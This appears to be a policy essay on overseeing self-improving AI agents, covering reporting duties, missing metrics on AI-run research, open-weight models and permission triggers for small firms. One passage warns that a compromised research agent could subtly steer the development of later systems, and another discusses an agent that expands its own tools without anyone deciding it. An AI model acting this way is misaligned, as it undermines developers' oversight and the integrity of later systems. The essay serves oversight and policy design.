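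A model's training computation no longer predicts its capability well. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, outperformed many leading models at programming, but almost certainly used too little computation to be covered by SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed that month. Lawmakers could revise the computation threshold, but then they would have to decide what counts as training, including whether to count all the computation used by a model that keeps learning while people use it.

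The paper's other question, what counts as a new model, is more relevant to an agent with fixed weights. Developers can combine existing models or put them in new scaffolds. Under a strict definition, they would have to file a report after every small adjustment, but a loose definition could miss an important change.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would require two kinds of report. At regular intervals, a covered company would disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in the systems it was training, storing or deploying, and explain how it had looked for them. Between those dates, it would report any major decision likely to substantially increase capabilities or the risk of severe harm, regardless of whether it called the result a new model, a new system or an update.

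They compare AI companies with banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a medicine that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does later. An agent that changes during use is more like the financial product.

In the test case, the developer would have to include its own agent's gain in the next regular report if it counted as a major new capability. An interim report is less certain because it depends on a company's decision, and nobody at the company decided to add the twelve tools. A regulator could close this gap by treating permission to self-edit, and any later expansion of it, as the major decision. The company would then have to explain the limits before the agent started to change.

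A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one. They also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. That seems right for the largest developers.

The proposal is a structure for regulation, and its two authors take no position on how strict it should be. Ball has since written, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, that the public mostly has to trust the leading labs to automate AI research safely. Even so, he doesn't support imposing safety standards on the labs yet, because he doubts that policymakers could design good ones. This is a fair worry about detailed technical standards, but a duty to report at intervals is much less demanding for a regulator.

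### Decide what companies should report

A regular report is useful only if it contains the right information. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper from October, identify three things that nobody reports systematically:

- how much of AI research and development AI systems now do
- how much computation goes to experiments that AI systems direct
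- how much of the improvement in models comes from ideas that AI systems produced

RAND's policy options are meant to perform well across a range of possible rates of progress, which is sensible when the rate is unknown. An option that works only if self-improvement is slow would fail when people needed it most, and one that assumes explosive progress is imminent could be very expensive if progress were gradual.

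The three missing figures could also be used to trigger reviews. For instance, a company might have to bring forward its next risk report if the share of computation used for AI-directed experiments doubled within a quarter. This would give some warning before the results appeared in a new model. It could also catch improvements to scaffolds if the company counted experiments on scaffolds as well as models.

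Sarma and colleagues warn that AI research agents inside a lab, much like trusted employees, have access to its most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised one of these agents could subtly influence the development of later systems. A review therefore needs to cover who can change an agent's instructions and memory, even if its test scores haven't changed.

Other researchers have found the same shortage of information. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as a patchwork of voluntary disclosures, and notes that existing transparency rules don't focus on the subject. A disclosure rule would do little without staff who can interpret the reports. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation receive at least $84 million a year and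 write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in capability.

### Open-weight models and small companies

Rules for large developers work less well once a developer publishes its model's weights. Anyone can then download the model, build a scaffold around it and let the agent edit itself. The developer can't see the changes or cut off access. Its last chance to act comes before publication, when most of the scaffolds people will use don't exist yet.

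A review at that point should therefore test the model in strong scaffolds and allow for better ones being built later. The developer can still monitor public results afterwards, retest the model and warn people about new dangers, but it can't recall the copies. Reports on automated research inside large labs, like those that Sarma and colleagues find missing, wouldn't cover someone who improves a downloaded model at home.

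Cloud providers could see some of this activity, but probably not enough. Goemans and colleagues note that monitoring customers who rent hardware to run their own models might require better techniques for checking data while keeping it private. This monitoring would not cover people who use their own hardware. For these cases, Goemans and colleagues recommend strengthening society's defences. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, whichever model or scaffold a customer used to design them.

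Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread far beyond the leading companies. They admit they have no very good answer for AI systems behind the frontier, and warn that strict controls on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty. Even then, they think large developers would need their own rules, because the most advanced systems would still pose distinctive risks.

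Ball and Ramakrishnan set a high spending threshold partly to spare small companies the burden of compliance. But a five-person company with a good scaffold might build a more capable network agent than the model's developer has, and no one could tell from its spending. Goemans and colleagues would give more responsibility to any company whose system is much more capable than its base model. This matches the risk better, but someone would first have to measure the difference in capability.

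The contract between a developer and a small company that rents its model could include a few triggers. If the company lets its agent edit itself, for example, it might have to keep a fixed list of permissions, save every version and report serious incidents within a set time. A licence for an open-weight model could include the same terms, but the developer would be unlikely to discover a violation.

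A small company can also adopt these triggers. At the prices in the threshold example, five runs a month would cost about $12,000 a year, which may be too much for some. A permission trigger costs far less because ordinary software can enforce it without a benchmark. The company could start by requiring human approval for new network connections, payments and changes to permissions, then add capability tests as the agent takes on riskier work.
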